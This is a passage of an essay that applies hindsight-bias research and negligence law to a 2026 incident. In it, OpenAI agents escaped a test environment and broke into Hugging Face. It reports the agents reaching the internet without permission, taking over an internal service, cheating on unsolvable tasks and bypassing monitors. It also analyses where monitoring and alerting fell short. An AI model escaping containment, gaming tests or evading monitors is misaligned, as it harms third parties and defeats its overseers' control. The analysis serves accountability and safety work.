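Accident investigators face a similar problem, because every cause they find has earlier causes. *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, examines where they stop looking. They may run out of evidence, but often they stop at something familiar that they accept as an explanation and know how to fix. Where they stop also depends on their purpose. Someone assigning blame looks for a person who could have acted differently, while an engineer looks for a part to change.

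The first reactions to the Hugging Face attack fit this description. In Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), one cybersecurity researcher says the test environment should have had no physical connection to the internet. Another blames a failure of isolation while the usual protections were off, and a third thinks OpenAI put too little effort into both the environment and its controls. All three are security specialists, and they faulted only the barrier around the models. Someone who trains models might also have asked why these models cheated on their tests, and a manager might have asked who let the tests continue. They could all be right, but the measure each one names depends partly on their profession.

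### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975. In one, people read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those who read the same account plus a statement that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups who read of a different outcome also gave a higher probability to the one they had read about.

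In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the outcome as too likely, so trying to disregard it does little to prevent this error.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of fault. Their participants read about a city that could pay for an extra precaution at a drawbridge against a winter flood. One group decided in advance whether the city should take the precaution. Another learned that a flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent. Both groups applied the same rule, that the city had to take the precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10%. In the first group, 24% wanted the precaution, while in the second 57% found the city negligent. A third group also heard a warning from the judge about hindsight, but the warning made no significant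 difference.

Later research supports the basic finding. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. Professional judges also show the bias, but they can sometimes resist it. In experiments with about 900 American judges, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) asked whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. The judges ruled much the same way whether or not they knew that the search had found evidence. This may be because the law on searches gives judges detailed rules to apply, whereas deciding whether someone was "negligent" depends a lot on impression.

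Some of the change in people's estimates after a disaster is reasonable, because the disaster is evidence. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a river floods in 2% of years and a 20% chance that it floods in 20% of years. The average is 5.6%, so under the 10% rule the city owes no precaution. After one flood, the higher figure becomes much more plausible and the average rises to about 15%, so the city owes the precaution from then on. But it would be a mistake to say the city owed it before the flood, when the best estimate was still 5.6%.

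### How courts narrow the list

Courts have to decide after the harm which precautions the defendant owed before it, and they have developed several filters for the purpose.

The harm must have been foreseeable, but the defendant need not have been able to predict exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because anyone could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was hard to predict.

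The claimant must also show that the missing measure would probably have prevented the harm. In a 1968 London case, a hospital doctor sent away a night watchman who was vomiting, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor should have examined him, but the hospital was not liable for the death because the man would probably have died even with treatment.

In many American design defect cases, the claimant has to name a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. It isn't enough to argue that a car would have been safer if it could go no faster than a bicycle. Cost matters too, as in the Hand formula, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity.

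A defendant who shows that nobody else in the industry took a precaution has some evidence of reasonable care, but not a full defence. Learned Hand, the judge who later proposed that formula, considered this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the sets were cheap and reliable. Hand ruled against the owners, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

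American federal courts also don't accept a later repair as evidence of negligence. They may accept it as evidence that the repair was possible, if the defendant disputes that. Without this rule, a company that improved its safeguards after an accident would supply evidence against itself.

### The filters applied to the Hugging Face attack

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general has told OpenAI to keep its records of the attack. Whatever the courts decide, the filters they apply help sort the measures critics say OpenAI should have taken.

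The need for better control was foreseeable, and the best evidence for this dates from before the attack. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises about an emergency at an AI company and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. That was a general warning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes three more specific ones:

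- In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were reaching the internet and exchanging messages without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained control of a shared internal service. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

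The leaders who handled the July incident did not understand how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. That would be a weak defence in court, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work.

OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes it easier to see which of many signals mattered, but the people responsible for judging the 27 June alert received it at the time and considered stopping the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is too harsh about 5 July, when staff acted within a day, though not thoroughly enough.

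Press reports can also claim more than OpenAI did. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, but the sentence they quote mentions only an earlier response. Whether that response would have prevented the attack depends on the measure.

| Omitted measure | Would it have worked? | Was it reasonable at the time? | Fault? |
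|---|---|---|---|
| Close every route from the tests to the internet | Probably | Mostly; some tests need outside software, but staff could load it beforehand | Probably |
| Keep the filters that block hacking requests | Probably | No; the test measures what a model can do without them | No |
| Give the models the stricter instructions used in OpenAI's products | Quite possibly | Yes, and it would have cost very little | Probably |
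| Monitor the tests and alert staff | Only if someone had then stopped them | Yes; OpenAI already monitored other work this way | Probably |
| Halt the tests until staff understood the earlier warnings | Probably, if they had also looked for other weaknesses | Yes; the main cost was delay | Yes |
| Remove the tasks that no model had solved | Possibly | Doubtful; hard tasks are useful in such a test | No, but it is a lesson |

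The evidence for stricter instructions comes from experiments after the attack. When OpenAI ran models with the software and instructions from its coding product, their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unclear. Still, telling a model which systems are off limits need not hide its abilities the way a filter would.

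Monitoring counts as a reasonable alternative because OpenAI was already using it. The company had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and it acknowledges that it did not cover every run in which a model used tools. A monitor that only raises alerts also would not have spoiled the measurement. IST found that the attack and two other groups of incidents, involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, happened without real-time monitoring. Even if leaving such tests unmonitored was common practice, that would not be a full defence for OpenAI under *The T.J. Hooper*.

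The clearest fault is the decision to let the tests continue. By 5 July, OpenAI had evidence from its own systems that its agents were getting past controls, and a longer halt would mainly have delayed some test results. Closing only the known weaknesses during that halt might not have prevented the attack, because the agents soon found another one. To prevent it, staff would have had to search for other weaknesses or monitor the agents after restarting the tests.

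The unsolved tasks, by contrast, are a weak reason to blame the people who designed the test, though they are a good reason to change the next one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks contributed to the attack. But OpenAI worked this out during the investigation, and there is little sign that anyone could have given the figure beforehand.

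### What OpenAI's replay adds

On 29 October, OpenAI published a test of whether its new monitoring system would have caught the attack. When the company replayed the recorded activity with the system switched on, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company believes this would have given staff time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach outside services.

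The replay is good evidence that the agents' behaviour was detectable, so OpenAI could no longer argue that no monitor would have flagged anything. The replay is much weaker evidence that the new system would have stopped this failure or will catch the next one.

OpenAI built the system after the attack, when its engineers knew what to look for. For its investigation, OpenAI made a monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation". The company has not said whether the replay used that monitor, but engineers who have studied an attack for weeks can hardly avoid using what they learned when they design a new system. Suppose one monitor would catch 90% of new kinds of incident and another only 20%, and engineers have adjusted them until both recognise the July attack. Both will pass the replay, so we can't tell from the result which one the company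 has.

The quick alert in the 20 September incident is better evidence, because the incident was real and nobody had the recording in advance. But one success is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

OpenAI also ran the replay itself. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) notes that nobody has published an independent validation and that OpenAI gives no detection rates. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an older version of the monitoring for three weeks and found that it left some activity unchecked, though OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems. OpenAI reported that in an earlier replay of different failures, its new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones but missed some actions, all of which it judged minor. Results from several cases, including misses, are more informative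 than a single detection. Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI could provide the missing independent check.

An alert also has to lead to action. For the monitoring to have prevented the attack, three things would have had to happen:

*chance of prevention = chance of an alert × chance that someone orders a stop × chance that the stop works*

Multiplying invented figures of 90%, 60% and 95% gives about 51%, which barely meets the legal standard of "more likely than not". If the chance of a stop order were 50% instead of 60%, the result would be about 43%, and the claim that monitoring would have prevented the attack would fail. The replay supports only the 90% figure. The chance of a stop order is the most doubtful figure, because on 27 June staff received an alert about the same kind of test, investigated it and let the test continue.

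The timing of an alert can also matter. According to Diario TI, false alarms are so common that only alerts from the most advanced training can wake staff at any hour, and most others reach them during working hours. If that rule covers tests like the one in July, the 30 hours depended partly on luck. OpenAI's report places part of the escape on the night of Thursday 9 July, and the break-in began on Saturday, so an alert held until Friday morning would still have been in time. Had everything happened a day later, the alert would have been held until Monday, after the break-in began on Sunday. OpenAI is working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes, which would largely solve this problem.

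### Critics whom nothing would satisfy

Some critics would find fault with a developer whatever it had done. They never say in advance which safeguards would be enough, they ignore what the missing measure would have cost, and they move on to another measure once the developer adopts the first. Their criticism gives companies no reason to improve, because they would blame a careful company as much as a careless one.

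Most critics make both strong and weak points, so a judge has to assess each point separately. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the August report, argues that reasonable monitoring, including the monitoring OpenAI routinely did for its products, would have caught the attack. That is a strong point, because it compares the company with its own practice at the time. The commentary also argues that the models had been probing their surroundings more and more often during training, and that this was "not that hidden". This point is weaker, because OpenAI measured the trend afterwards, with a monitor it had improved for the purpose. A pattern is much easier to see on a finished chart than in millions of separate records.

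A developer can also dismiss serious criticism by calling the critic impossible to please. The Center for AI Safety argues that strengthening computer security enough to contain AI reliably will probably take years, while AI abilities are advancing much faster, so there may be many more escapes unless development slows down. Future events can confirm or refute this forecast. If it is right, the fault lies in building models faster than anyone can learn to contain them rather than in any single missing measure, so pointing to 25 new safeguards would not answer the criticism.

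### Developers who could never have known

The opposite misuse is to call every failure unforeseeable. Any failure is new if someone describes it in enough detail, so the judge should ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, as in the case of the paraffin lamp. Nobody could have predicted that these agents would use these weaknesses to break into this company on that weekend. But OpenAI had built the test environment to prevent AI agents from getting out and entering someone else's system, so this kind of harm was foreseeable.

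When OpenAI suspended its model for very long tasks, it called the failures novel. Such claims are sometimes true, and novelty may well excuse the lack of a specific test, but it doesn't excuse the lack of general protection, because developers know that their tests are incomplete. *How we measure alignment* says that OpenAI can't test a model in every possible situation and often builds tests from failures it has already found. A company that knows this should expect surprises, and it can prepare for them with barriers, monitoring and a way to stop the model quickly, which don't depend on predicting the exact failure.

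Outsiders can also check a developer's excuses against its earlier estimates. If a developer lists 100 independent ways its safeguards could fail and gives each a 1% chance per year, it should expect about one failure a year. If five happen in one year, the developer can call each of them very unlikely, but the chance of five or more would be about 0.3% if its estimates were right. The estimates were almost certainly too low. A developer that never writes its estimates down avoids this check, so outsiders should give its claims of bad luck less credit.

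A developer also can't excuse a failure as new once that kind of failure is well known. After July, no leading developer could say it had never heard of a model escaping from a cybersecurity test, so the same failure at any of these companies would be a much more serious fault in 2027 than it was in 2026.

### A quiet year

When nothing goes wrong, people make the converse mistake and conclude that no measure was missing. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to have good safeguards, with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, or bad ones, with a 20% chance. A year without a serious failure is 99% likely in the first case and 80% likely in the second, so the outsider's confidence that the safeguards are good should rise from 50% to about 55%. It would take 14 such years to reach 95%, and the developer would have replaced its models many times by then.

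This assumes that everyone hears about the failures. If the company discovers only half of its serious failures within a year, a year with no known failures raises the outsider's confidence to less than 53%.

Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that developers and testers took at least several days, and in some cases weeks or months, to detect the incidents made public in summer 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 test records revealed three break-ins by the company's models but missed some other records. In August, the company found a fourth break-in among those, dating from January. For those seven months, anyone who believed that early 2026 had been free of incidents would have been wrong and had no way to tell from the known incidents.

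Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. That is much better evidence than a lack of reports when nobody has searched. The evidence would be stronger still if staff first planted 100 realistic fake incidents in the records and reported how many the search found.

The public sees even less. In September, Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not public, in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. This doesn't show that a disaster was close, since many of the incidents came from safety tests and the companies' sources knew of no tangible harm from most of them. But a company's staff can be dealing with many incidents in a year that looks quiet to the public.

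### A test to write down before the failure

A developer can settle many of these disputes in advance by keeping a dated register of the measures it has decided not to take. For each one, it records the kind of failure the measure would address, the reason for leaving it out, and the event that would make the company reconsider. These entries are invented:

| Measure left out | Kind of failure | Reason | Reconsider when |
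|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor every test run | A model acts outside its test | Adds 20% to the computing cost | Any model contacts an outside system |
| A second engineer checks each test environment | Someone sets up a barrier wrongly | Delays 300 tests a week by a day | Staff find two such mistakes in a month |
| Run tests in a building without internet | A model finds an unknown weakness | Costs $40 million and takes nine months | A model reaches the next capability threshold |

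Outside reviewers should be able to propose entries, and the company should have to answer each proposal within a fixed time, such as 60 days. Critics would then also have to name a measure while its value is still uncertain, which is a fair demand.

After a failure, the judge takes each omitted measure and asks:

1. Did the register, or any evidence the company already had, point to this kind of failure?
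2. Could the company have taken the measure at the time?
3. Would the measure probably have prevented the harm or greatly reduced it, counting everything that people would have had to do?
4. Was it worth its cost on the estimates of that date, under a rule fixed beforehand?

The omission is a fault if all four answers are yes. If the company had no register, or left out a danger any competent reviewer would have listed, the judge should answer the first question as if the entry existed. Otherwise, companies would gain by not thinking about what could go wrong.

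Because warnings against hindsight don't work well, the judge should also get opinions from people who don't know the outcome. An organiser can remove the names from the company's file, cut it off at the day before the failure, and mix it with files from projects where nothing went wrong. If 15 of 20 reviewers would have demanded the measure, hindsight is unlikely to explain the verdict. If only three would have, the judge should be very reluctant to call the omission a fault. For a famous case such as the Hugging Face attack, the organiser would also have to change details that reviewers might recognise.

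Company lawyers will probably object to the register, because a list of rejected precautions would help anyone suing the company and any attacker looking for weak points. The company could file the register with a regulator or an outside assessor and keep the details secret unless there was a serious failure. The legal risk would remain, but a dated record of sensible reasons would also be the company's best defence.

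If a missing measure fails the first question because nobody could have been expected to think of it, it counts as a lesson rather than a fault. It goes into the register with the date of the failure, and the company has to adopt it or write down why not. If the same kind of failure happens again, the company can no longer say it didn't know.
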